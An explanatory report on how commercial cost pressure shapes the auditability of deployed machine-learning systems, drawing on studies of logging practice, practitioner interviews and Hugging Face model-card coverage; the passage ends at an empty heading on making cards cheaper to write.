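# How commercial cost pressure shapes the auditability of deployed machine learning

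## What makes a deployed system auditable, and what that costs

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A system is deployed once an organisation uses it for real work, such as scoring loan applications, sorting job candidates or answering customers. The firm that makes the system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is the deployer. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from the software company that made it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

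An audit is an independent check of a deployed system against a stated standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or the provider's own promises. Auditability is how fully the available records and access allow that check. Auditors need records because they usually arrive late. By the time someone complains, the provider may have changed the model several times, and any unrecorded details of earlier versions are lost. But keeping records takes money and staff time and slows releases. Cost pressure is the incentive to skip such work, which is a concern for firms that compete on price and release dates. It may explain many of the gaps that auditors find, though firms also have other reasons for not keeping records.

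### Auditability, transparency and explainability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) takes its definition of auditability from a systematic review by Li and Goel (2024), in which auditability "enables interested third parties to probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior". Disclosure achieves this by giving outsiders the information they need to monitor the system, criticise it and find its errors and biases. The paper adds an older idea, reviewability, which stresses orderly documentation inside the firm and access to the system's logs.

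Auditability is different from transparency and explainability, though people often confuse them. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available, and explainability means that a person can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A bank could publish a long and honest description of its credit model but keep no record of individual decisions, and then nobody could check whether it had treated a given applicant by its own rules. If the bank instead uses a large neural network whose inner workings nobody can explain, but keeps the inputs, the outputs and the model version, an auditor can compare thousands of decisions to test for discrimination. Transparency and explainability help an auditor, as Verma and colleagues say, but a system can be auditable without being strong in either.

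Auditability also comes in degrees. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, has a secret formula. But journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did, and reported in 2016 that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white ones. Its maker disputed the charge of bias. The journalists could raise that charge using only scores and outcomes, but a defendant could not use the same data to find out how the program had calculated his score.

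### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman's loan application in March, and she complains in September. An investigator would want four kinds of records.

The log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system received, did and returned. The investigator can use it to find the income figure the system read, the score it gave this application and the cut-off it applied. If the system read 3,100 where the applicant had typed 31,000, the inquiry may end there. When a request passes through several programs, the linked log entries for all the steps form a trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software), counts every model call, tool use and change of state as part of the trace.

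The investigator can use the version history to see which model and settings were live that day, and who approved them. The bank may have replaced the model in June, so testing the September model would prove little about a March refusal.

Documentation is a written account of a model's purpose, data, training, tests and limits. Its short standard form is the model card. With their major models, AI developers also publish a system card, a longer report on capabilities and safety tests. The investigator uses this documentation to find out whether the bank should have used the model on this applicant at all. If the makers trained the model on salaried employees and the applicant runs her own shop, the decision may be unsound even if the log is complete and accurate.

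An evaluation is a planned test of a model's performance or safety, before or after release. Its results can show how well a lending model works for a particular group of applicants, for instance how often it refuses self-employed people who would have repaid.

All this gives the bank traceability, the ability to follow one output back to the model version, input, settings and people that produced it. The definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE standards, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes, is broader and covers any relationship one can establish between parts of a project, such as a requirement and its test.

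Firms often have the records needed to audit a system but can't connect them. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chat assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need the model version, the standing instructions to the model, the settings for its answers, the approvals and any emergency fixes. In many real deployments, the researchers write, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a single ledger in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that later changes can be detected. They acknowledge that even a perfect ledger gives only the order of events, so investigators would still have to judge whether a change in settings caused the bad advice.

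### What the records cost

The fullest list of logging's drawbacks comes from a study of ordinary software. In *A Qualitative Study of the Benefits and Costs of Logging*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 66 developers of popular open-source projects with open-ended questions and read 223 issue reports (developers' notes on faults and requests) from three large data-processing projects.

| Cost of logging | Mentions in the survey | Issue reports |
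|---|---|---|
| Slower running | 44 | 10 |
| Noise that hides important entries | 40 | 38 |
| Storage | 27 | 11 |
| Writing and maintaining the logging code | 13 | 30 |
| Collecting, processing and managing logs | 10 | 16 |
| Confusing users | 8 | 88 |
| Exposing sensitive information | 2 | 9 |

Developers think first of speed, but the reports deal far more with misleading messages. Only about 5% of the developers whom Li and colleagues approached answered, and none of the three projects is a machine-learning product, so the list of drawbacks probably applies to machine learning better than the proportions do.

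How much logging slows a system depends on how engineers build the log. In one of the issue reports, a database process ran 20% faster once developers disabled a single logging statement that the program executed thousands of times. By contrast, *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes a storage system that logs every operation for audits under the EU's data protection law and loses less than 2% of its throughput. It writes the log in the background, so users don't wait for it, and compresses the log about fivefold. A firm can therefore reduce the slowdown by paying for engineering time up front.

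Storage grows with the retention period, the time a firm keeps a record before deleting it. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on logs, reports that sparse logs miss evidence, while dense logs make it hard to find and slow the program down. Someone must also read the stored records, though software can do part of that work. *Insights Generator* (2026) reports that five AI systems for analysing collections of agent traces cost on average between $5 and $44 per run and took between 15 and 48 minutes. A firm could afford this for a serious complaint, but not for every routine decision.

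Documentation and evaluations take up people's time more than disk space. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers often work on several projects at once and tend to see documenting data as slow and optional. Evaluations can also delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. It adds that audits cost more when they must provide greater certainty, and that a company that pays for them may lose ground to rivals that do not.

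The last cost is legal, because a record that helps a firm defend itself can also be used against it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* (2026) points out that company directors rely on written records to defend themselves, while opponents in court can demand the records that AI tools generate automatically. HR Law Watch's *AI in workforce decisions* (2026) recommends that outside lawyers commission any review of an AI tool, because a court is far more likely to treat a review by the personnel department as an ordinary business record, without the protection of legal privilege. The law firm Skadden (2026), writing about AI transcripts of meetings, considers routine deletion defensible in normal circumstances, but once a duty to preserve evidence applies, the same deletion can expose a company to a charge of destroying evidence.

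### Technical debt

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google, gave an early account of why firms put such work off. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut to ship sooner is borrowing time, and the interest is harder maintenance later. The Google engineers argued that machine-learning systems accumulate this debt unusually easily, because building and launching them is fairly quick but maintaining them is not. The learning code may be 5% of a mature system or less, and most of the rest moves data in and out of it.

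Several of the article's examples concern records. Engineers treat a system's configuration (which data it uses, with which settings) as an afterthought, although a note such as "feature A was logged wrongly for three days in September" may be exactly what an investigator needs. Changing one input can alter the weight of all the others, so a gap in the version history is hard to fill by guesswork. Random steps in training and in parallel computing make it difficult to reproduce an experiment's result. The article reports experience rather than measurements, and it is about a firm maintaining its own systems, not about outside scrutiny.

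Calling missing records technical debt understates the problem. A team can rewrite bad code next year, but it cannot go back and log last year's decisions. Bad code burdens the firm itself, while much of the harm from a missing log falls on other people, such as an applicant who cannot show that the bank misread her income.

### When a firm keeps a record

A little algebra makes the conflict plain. A firm that looks only to its own interest keeps a record if

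*c* < *b* + *qF*

where *c* is the cost of the record per decision, *b* is its value to the firm (for finding faults, say), *q* is the chance that someone demands it, and *F* is what the firm loses if the record is missing. Society wants the firm to keep the record if

*c* < *b* + *e*

where *e* is the record's value to everyone else. *F* drops out of the second condition because a fine or a damages payment mostly moves money from one pocket to another.

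In an invented example, the record costs $0.002 per decision and is worth $0.001 to the firm and $0.002 to others. One decision in 100,000 leads to a demand, and a missing record then costs the firm $50 (*F*). For the firm, the right-hand side is $0.001 + $0.0005 = $0.0015, less than the cost, so it drops the record. For society it is $0.003, so the record is worth keeping. Over ten million decisions a year, dropping the record saves the firm $5,000 and leaves society as a whole $10,000 worse off. If *F* were $200, the firm's side would also be $0.003 and it would keep the record; it breaks even at an *F* of $100. With *F* still at $50, the firm would keep the record if demands came more than twice as often or if the cost fell below $0.0015.

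In practice nobody at the firm knows *q* precisely, and *c* falls as the number of decisions grows, because much of it is engineering work that a firm pays for once. A $10,000 set-up costs a lender a tenth of a cent per decision if it makes ten million decisions, and a dollar per decision if it makes ten thousand.

A legal duty to keep records, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for automatic logs, works by raising *q* and *F*. The duty is economically sustainable if firms comply because skipping the records would save them little or cost them more than keeping them. This is easier to achieve when *c* is small relative to the profit per decision. A lender that earns $100 on a loan would hardly notice a cost of $0.002, but a chatbot firm that earns $0.004 on an answer would lose half its profit and have a strong reason to evade the rule or lobby against it.

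### Other reasons for a missing record

Liability, as well as cost, may explain why a firm doesn't keep a record, and the two motives can look much the same from outside. If *G* is the damage the record would do to the firm once someone demanded it, the firm's condition for keeping the record becomes *c* < *b* + *q*(*F* − *G*). In the example with *F* at $50, a *G* of $200 makes the right-hand side negative, so the firm would not keep the record even if it cost nothing.

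Secrecy explains why a firm would refuse to show its records better than it explains why the records don't exist, since a firm can keep a log without sharing it. But Verma and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may deliberately obscure their processes to keep auditors out, citing trade secrets. Privacy is a more legitimate reason to limit records. A loan log is full of personal data, and Li and colleagues found a report of a program that had written users' passwords into its logs in plain text. However, a firm can mask the sensitive fields and keep the rest, so privacy doesn't fully explain a complete lack of records.

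Lack of skill, such as a team not knowing what an auditor will ask for, is harder to separate from cost, because firms can hire skilled people. A record may also have no reader. If nobody ever asks for it and the engineers have no use for it, *b* and *q* are close to zero, and even a trivial cost is enough to stop the firm from keeping it. Calling this a cost problem is accurate but not very helpful, because the cheaper remedy may be to create a reader.

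### How to tell whether cost was the cause

The best evidence that cost shapes a practice is that the practice changes when its price, or the penalty for neglecting it, changes. A fall in price is the clearer test, because a large enough penalty can also overcome secrecy or fear of lawsuits. But other things usually change at the same time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of AI practitioners, found that many of them once neglected tests for unfair treatment of different groups, and that in studies after 2023 many reported established procedures. The spread of free testing tools had lowered the cost, but some employers had also begun to encourage the work, so the change can't be attributed to price alone.

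In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 735 cases in which open-source developers removed logging code, and looked for the reason in the code and the discussion around it. Developers removed it to save computing resources in 29 cases, to protect sensitive information in 17, to cut noise in 59, and as part of a general tidying of the code in 227. Few removals were therefore attributed directly to computing costs. These figures may understate cost pressure in companies, because open-source developers do not pay their users' storage bills and a study of removals misses logging code that was never written.

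A measured cost is weaker evidence. The 20% slowdown in the database shows that a firm could have a motive to keep fewer records, but a firm may keep records despite a high cost or drop ones that cost almost nothing.

An omission alone is the weakest kind of evidence. Yuan and colleagues could not establish a reason for 59 of the removals they studied, even with the code in front of them. They also describe a change to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, in which a developer deleted two statements that logged every incoming request in full. The developer complained that the program kept logging requests after its operators had switched request logging off. Someone who saw only the deleted lines might have blamed the price of storage.

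## What engineers log when no rule asks for it

Researchers have to read working code and compare what it records with what an auditor would need to find missing log statements. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues did this for 85 open-source projects in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2025). Open-source developers mostly decide for themselves what to log, so their code is a fair guide to what engineers record by choice.

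### What the code records

The researchers wanted projects whose developers had already shown an interest in fairness, privacy or similar matters, so they looked for projects that used software libraries (packages of code that programmers import into their own programs) designed for such work. They searched academic papers and websites and found 37 of these libraries. They kept 20, all for the programming language Python, that had more than one contributor, some activity since 2020 and at least 100 stars, the equivalent of "likes" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then searched GitHub for projects that import any of the 20 and found 215. After dropping projects with fewer than 50 recorded changes or no stars, they had 85.

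A web search for logging tools gave another 20 libraries. Some are general, such as Python's logging module, while others, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, record a model's training runs. After discarding lines that only set up the logging, the researchers had 2,937 log statements, the lines of code that write an entry to a log. They randomly sampled 340, in proportion to each library's share. Two researchers read each statement with the code around it and sorted it by the kind of measurement it recorded, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

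| What the log statement records | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement (debugging messages and other general information) | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |
| Fairness, privacy or explanations | 0 | 0% |

Engineers rarely log even performance figures, but the last row matters most to an auditor. The missing measures include gaps in a model's results between demographic groups, epsilon, which limits how much an algorithm can reveal about any one person, and SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. With SHAP values in the log, someone investigating a refused loan could see how much the applicant's income counted.

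Finding no fairness or privacy measures in a sample of 340 statements is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.9%, or some 26 of the 2,937 statements. One might expect few fairness entries anyway, because only 14 of the 85 projects used a fairness library, and they called it just 118 times. Still, if developers had logged the results of half those calls, about seven such statements should have appeared in the sample. The absence of privacy measures is more striking, because developers in 26 projects did use privacy functions, calling them 5,120 times.

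In one credit-risk project, the developers computed fairness scores and saved them to a CSV file. An auditor could use that file if it survived, but a CSV file doesn't by itself show which date or model version a score belongs to.

Open-source code also may not show what a production system logs. A bank, for example, may record every request to its credit model in server software separate from the model's code, and a search of GitHub would miss this. The study also counts lines of code, and a single line inside a training loop can write thousands of log entries. Foalem and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for proprietary systems. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (2026), a plan for a larger survey of GitHub projects, repeats this warning and describes the practical use of machine-learning logging tools as little understood. The 2025 study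 is therefore good evidence of engineers' habits but not of what banks or hospitals keep. It probably understates the gap among open-source projects, though, because the researchers picked the developers most likely to care.

### Who needs the entry

The simplest explanation is that engineers log what they will need themselves. Someone training a model may run it dozens of times with different settings, and she can't tell which run was best without a record of the settings and results. Debugging messages help her when the program crashes. But an old fairness score is mostly useful to other people, such as a rejected applicant or an auditor.

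An earlier study by some of the same researchers fits this explanation. In *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023) examined 110 open-source projects and sorted about 2,000 log statements by stage of work. Model training accounted for 36%, evaluation for 6%, and deployment, the stage at which a system starts to affect outsiders, for less than 4%. However, training also takes up more of the code than the other stages, so the difference in logging effort is smaller than these figures suggest.

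For the 2025 study, Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors to the 85 projects and received 22 replies. All 22 agreed that logging performance is essential for an audit, and 21 agreed that logging fairness is vital. When asked which measures they themselves consider, document or log, 20 named performance measures and nobody named individual fairness, a check that the model treats similar people alike. One respondent wrote that "my goal is to capture only system related events" and data flow, to fix performance problems and spot leaks. The survey can't show how common such views are in companies, because only 0.8% of the people emailed replied and more than half of the respondents were researchers.

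The explanation fits SHAP values and similar measures less well. They help engineers too, for instance by exposing a model that relies on the wrong input, and 47 of the 85 projects used libraries for explaining or visualising models. Yet none of the sampled statements logged such a value. Perhaps engineers look at the chart once, fix the model and move on. If so, they log only those useful measures that they expect to need again.

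The code samples in both studies suggest that the logging tools already have the necessary functions. The logging command in Weights & Biases takes a list of names and values, and the engineer chooses the names, so the line that records a training error could just as easily record a gap in approval rates between men and women. MLflow works in much the same way, and the fairness libraries already calculate the scores. But the tools mostly don't prompt engineers to log them, and Foalem and colleagues want tool makers to add features that suggest suitable measures for each kind of application. In the 2023 study, general-purpose log statements outnumbered specialised ones by eleven to one, and Foalem and colleagues suspect that many developers don't know the specialised tools exist.

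Adding one line to an existing logging system takes very little time, although installing such a system takes longer. Under the decision rule set out earlier, even adding that line can be too much work if the engineer has no use for the record.

AI coding agents offer a rough check on this reading because they write and submit code with little human help, so log statements take developers much less time. If developers' time had been the main obstacle, agents should log more than people do. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 code contributions by agents with 3,276 by humans in 81 popular open-source projects. The agents changed logging code less often than the humans did in 58.4% of the projects, but where both added log statements, the agents added 30% more per thousand lines.

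People rarely gave the agents explicit instructions about logging (4.7%), and the agents failed to carry out constructive requests 67% of the time. Humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logging code. Cheaper code has therefore not reliably brought more logging, and human repairs use up some of the savings. The comparison is limited evidence for this question because it covers software in general, and because agents that learned from human code may have picked up human habits.

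### What practitioners say about cost

Researchers can't tell from code alone why a developer left something out, so they have also interviewed developers. The two most detailed sets of interviews date from 2021 and 2022. Both the tools and the legal setting have changed since then, so the interviews are better evidence of past practice than of current practice.

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups and other small companies. Eight wanted better versioning, the practice of keeping each version of a model and its data, and four described doing it extensively. Those four included both interviewees from the two best-funded companies in the study, but only two of the other 15. One of these two, at a pet-care startup with fewer than 15 employees, could afford the storage only because Google had awarded the firm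 cloud credits.

That startup kept a record when the price of keeping it fell, which is the best kind of evidence for cost pressure. But it is only one firm, and Hopkins and Booth don't report what it did when the credits ran out. Another interviewee considered the company "too early" to invest in versioning. Seven complained that machine-learning specialists were hard to hire, but they didn't give this as the reason for a missing record. None of the reported reasons for poor versioning was a deadline.

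Money wasn't the only influence on record-keeping in these interviews. Most teams passed on what they knew about their data by word of mouth, and only one interviewee, in a city's analytics office, described a deliberate effort to write it down. Hopkins and Booth suspect that the office's public role explains the difference. Firms may also underestimate how much records benefit them. One well-funded company spent more than six months of engineering time changing how it handled data to comply with the EU's data protection law, and the interviewee there thought the work had greatly benefited the company.

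*Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) addresses time and staffing more directly. Chang and Custis interviewed 24 practitioners at large technology companies, AI platform companies and consultancies about written documentation. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury". The technology chief of another startup said he couldn't justify hiring a risk manager because his board would prefer another data scientist or more product features. In many cases, managers or clients set aside no time for writing documentation. Chang and Custis don't report how often practitioners named budget, time or staffing.

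The interviewees gave other reasons for not documenting models at least as prominently. Engineers saw little point in writing down what they already knew, and doing so didn't help them get promoted. Companies guarded the workings of their models as trade secrets. Some clients told consultants not to prioritize documentation. Delay made documentation harder, because details had to be reconstructed and, at larger firms, the person who understood a model had often left. One data scientist had to rerun calculations to fill in details that nobody had recorded at the time.

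Interviews like these record opinions, and "we had no time" is ambiguous. It can mean that a team was overstretched or that it gave the work the lowest priority, and people admit to a busy schedule more easily than to a lack of interest. Chang and Custis also chose people whose jobs already involved documentation, who probably value it more than their colleagues do.

Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber (2025), in *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, interviewed six people at four Swedish companies that build or maintain AI systems for clients. All four companies named efficient use of labour and computing power as a main priority, but only one linked savings to poor records. Its representatives said that a push for immediate savings usually leads to shortcuts, such as inadequate testing or documentation, that make later maintenance much harder. None of the trade-offs the companies listed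 involved release deadlines.

The company that complained specialises in maintaining AI systems, including ones that other firms built, so it has to deal with other people's shortcuts. Two of the remaining three invest in supporting documentation to keep their systems easy to maintain. All four faced budget pressure, but firms still paid for records that would save them work later. There was less support for records meant for outsiders. One company said customers rarely care whether anyone can explain a model as long as it does its job. Four firms from one country are too few to generalise from, but the pattern matches the one in the open-source code.

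*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, still treats the limited logging of fairness and similar information as a sign of the gap between proposals and practice. The causes it lists include integration costs and a lack of incentives, clear ownership or commitment from the top for work with no immediate functional benefit. One respondent to the 2025 survey had also said that such information went unlogged because "the top-down commitment is missing". The review summarises older studies, however, so it adds little independent confirmation.

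*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* has more evidence of change. Many studies from 2018 to 2022 found that responsible AI work went undocumented, and attributed this largely to limited awareness and weak incentives. In several recent studies, some practitioners had documentation in their performance targets and kept it up even though it remained laborious, which suggests that the lack of reward for engineers had been a large part of the problem. Practitioners still struggle to keep documents current when models change quickly, and some worry that the work is becoming a compliance exercise.

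## Model cards on Hugging Face

Researchers can compare what practitioners say about documentation with what they publish on Hugging Face, the largest public store of machine-learning models. Anyone, from a student to Google or Meta, can upload a model there and write a model card for it. The site supplies a template but lets developers decide what to report, as Liu, Jin and colleagues note in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024). The law adds little pressure. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them, but Chae, Kim and colleagues explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) that free and open-source models are generally exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk". A 2023 US rule did require similar information for some clinical software.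 Model cards on Hugging Face therefore mostly show what developers choose to document.

### The template

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Hugging Face, which she later joined, adopted the format. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels and the datasheets for electronic parts.

The original template has nine sections, which *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) breaks down into their parts. The first gives basic details, such as the maker, version and licence, and the second gives the intended and unsuitable uses. The third, "Factors", lists the groups of people or conditions for which the model may work better or worse. The next three cover the performance measures, the test data and the training data. "Quantitative analyses" gives the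 results for single factors and for combinations of them. For example, a card for a face-recognition model would state the error rate for women, for older people and for older women. The last two sections are for ethical considerations and for caveats and recommendations.

These entries take very different amounts of work. A developer can state a licence in one line, but reporting error rates by group requires test data labelled by group and time to run the test.

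On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file with a short machine-readable header. In the header, the uploader can name the licence, the training datasets and the base model, which is the existing model they adapted. An auditor tracing a model's origins would start there.

### What developers fill in

Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used software to search the cards for keywords that indicate each section.

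| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly describe how they built the model, which matches what engineers choose to log. They write much less about how well it works and where it fails. A section can also be present but not useful. When the researchers sorted the text by theme, they found performance results in only 27% of the evaluation sections, though their method may have missed some results in tables. The results tended to be overall scores, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

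### Changes since 2022

By mid-2024 the site held about ten times as many models. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, studied the 456,545 that were ready for use in June of that year. Some software libraries create a card automatically, with headings followed by "More information needed", so the researchers removed this filler before counting. They found an evaluation for 15.9% of the models and a description of risks or limitations for 2.2%. About one model in a thousand had both of these and a figure for carbon emissions.

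The drop from 17.4% to 2.2% is partly due to stricter counting, and the first figure is a share of cards while the second is a share of models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. It found that 14% of 450,000 cards mentioned risks in July 2024, but 96% of those risk sections were identical to text in a set of 2,672 cards, so only about 0.6% of all cards contributed a risk section of their own. Copying can be reasonable when a developer has barely changed someone else's model, but a copied section isn't evidence that anyone tested the new one.

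The records an auditor needs to trace a model are also incomplete. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, collected data on 760,460 models in July 2024. Only 37.8% had a licence declared in the header, 15.4% a base model and 9.9% a training dataset, although nearly every model must have had a training dataset. Some base model declarations were useless. In 675 cases a model was listed as its own base model, and in 16,477 the uploader gave the base model's name without its owner, which is ambiguous because many models share a name.

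The most popular models appear much better documented. Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them, a licence for 85% and at least some safety information for 75%. But they identified safety information by keyword, so a vague warning could count. They complain that safety sections often state that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure.

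Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, provide the largest count, covering 1.86 million models.

| Date and source | Models | With a card | With risks, limitations or safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, Liang and colleagues | 74,970 | 43% | 17% of cards |
| June 2024, Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready for use | not reported | 2.2% of models, filler removed |
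| July 2024, Rao and colleagues | about 750,000 | 60% | 14% of cards, mostly copied |
| 2025, Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 67% | not reported |
| January 2026, Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | 75% of models |

Cards have become more common, but there is no sign that risk information has across the whole site. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024), a personal project with preliminary results, tracked only models with at least three likes, until September 2023. It found that the share of cards with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% in about three years. Over the same period, the share of models that listed training data in the header fell from about 40% to 30%. An earlier count of 159,000 models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found licences for 32% and datasets for 14%. By July 2024,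 licences had become somewhat more common and datasets less so.

Laufer and colleagues found that when developers adapt one another's models, the new cards tend to be shorter than those of the models they came from, and more often consist of template or automatically generated text. Schölzel found that developers rarely update a card once they have finished it. Auditors can still look up earlier versions, because the site keeps each card's history.

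### What a card costs and what it earns

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, an AI researcher employed by Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each, which comes to $40 per card at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. Forty minutes leaves little time for new tests, so this is roughly the cost of writing down what is already known.

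The researchers tested whether better cards attract users. They posted 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. The control group was 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the control group showed no significant change.

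Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch included Thanksgiving too. With only 16 models in the successful batch, a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the increase. The experiment is better than a comparison of models with and without cards, but it is weak evidence that cards raise downloads. Schölzel found that models whose cards had a risk section gained about 20 more likes, but he warns that popularity may lead developers to write fuller cards.

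Even a real 29% increase in downloads might not persuade many developers to write model cards. Someone who gives a model away earns nothing directly from extra downloads, though a company may gain customers and a researcher may gain citations. A hobbyist uploading her twentieth variant of a model may spend longer on a 40-minute card than on the rest of the work.

### Does cost explain the gaps?

If cost were the main obstacle, developers would fill in the entries that take little work and skip those that take more. The figures from mid-2024 partly fit this pattern. Licences, which take seconds to declare, were listed for 38% of models, evaluations for 16% and risks for 2%. Liang and colleagues also cite a Hugging Face survey in which users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write.

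But labour cost can't plausibly explain why 62% of uploaders didn't declare a licence, which takes only one line of text. Stalnaker and colleagues checked the 100 most-downloaded models without a licence in the header and found one elsewhere for 16 of them. Labour cost explains missing training datasets even less well. A developer normally knows what data she used and can name it in seconds, yet datasets appeared less often than evaluations, which take real work. Some developers may have left datasets out because naming them can invite a copyright claim or because the data is private, but Stalnaker and colleagues didn't ask for their reasons.

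Leaving the licence out of a model card's header can also shift the cost of finding it to someone else. The same researchers considered using a language model to search the rest of each card for licences, and estimated that this would cost one to three cents per model, or up to $22,800 for the whole collection. They decided to rely on the headers instead.

Comparing hobbyists with companies gives another test, because companies can more easily spare 40 minutes. Individuals contributed about 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues studied. In a closer analysis of some 7,100 models with public training data, larger teams were more likely to document risks, as one would expect if labour were scarce, though a large team is also more likely to include someone who knows how to assess risks. Being a company made no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for team size, popularity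 and other factors.

Among 789 of these models that had competed on a public leaderboard for language models, companies' odds of documenting risks were less than a fifth of what the other factors would predict. Models with higher scores were also less likely to have risk documentation. Only about 70 of the 789 had any, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but a simple shortage of money does not easily explain their direction. Competition for rank may draw effort away from documentation, and Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that developers may fear losing users if they disclose risks.

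Companies sometimes leave model cards unwritten or nearly empty even when they have the money to complete them. Stalnaker and colleagues found that the card for an OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads contained almost nothing except training settings and software versions. Hugging Face staff wrote the card for a Microsoft model that reads text in images because the Microsoft team hadn't. A research paper already described that model, so the team may have considered a card redundant.

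Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models in Liang's study averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and were more than twice as likely to discuss limitations. But among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms the documentation contained. The developer's identity predicted this much better. Meta and Google used many such terms, while the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. All 500 models are popular, so this doesn't show that popularity is irrelevant across the site, but it suggests that once a model has many users, the card's content depends more on the developer's habits and policies than on its audience or budget.

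### A card without a reader

A rival explanation for missing model cards is that most uploaders have nobody to write for. Only 5.5% of the models in the study by Chakraborti and colleagues had been used in any application on the site. Stalnaker and colleagues found 5,660 models named *ppo-LunarLander-v2*, most of them probably from a programming exercise in which a model learns to land a simulated spacecraft. Auditors don't need cards for these models, so counting every such upload as a failure of documentation makes the problem look worse than it is.

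Users' questions offer more direct evidence. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer found that only 9,211 of 480,691 models (1.9%) had any discussion on their discussion pages in January 2024. In a sample of 419 user questions, a card that followed Mitchell's template would have answered 178 (42.5%). For 22 questions, the answer was already in the model's card.

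Some people want the information that belongs in a model card, and a fuller card would save them time, but they rarely ask for the parts that matter most in an audit. Most questions that a card could answer were about training, licences, intended uses and data. Only one was about results for combinations of groups, and none were about ethical considerations or caveats. Many of the other questions were about how to run the model or what hardware it needs.

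This fits the low rate of risk documentation better than cost alone does. It also shows that demand is a limited guide, because the people asking are developers. If a downloaded model helps a company reject a job applicant, the applicant probably doesn't know which model it was and won't post a question on its page. Under the earlier decision rule, the uploader has little reason to write the card, however useful it would be to that applicant.

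Even popular models have cards with gaps, which a lack of readers cannot explain. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 such models' cards and found that six had no section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The 18 cards were unusually long, with a median of 1,039 words, compared with 451 for the study's whole group of frequently downloaded models.

### Making cards cheaper to write

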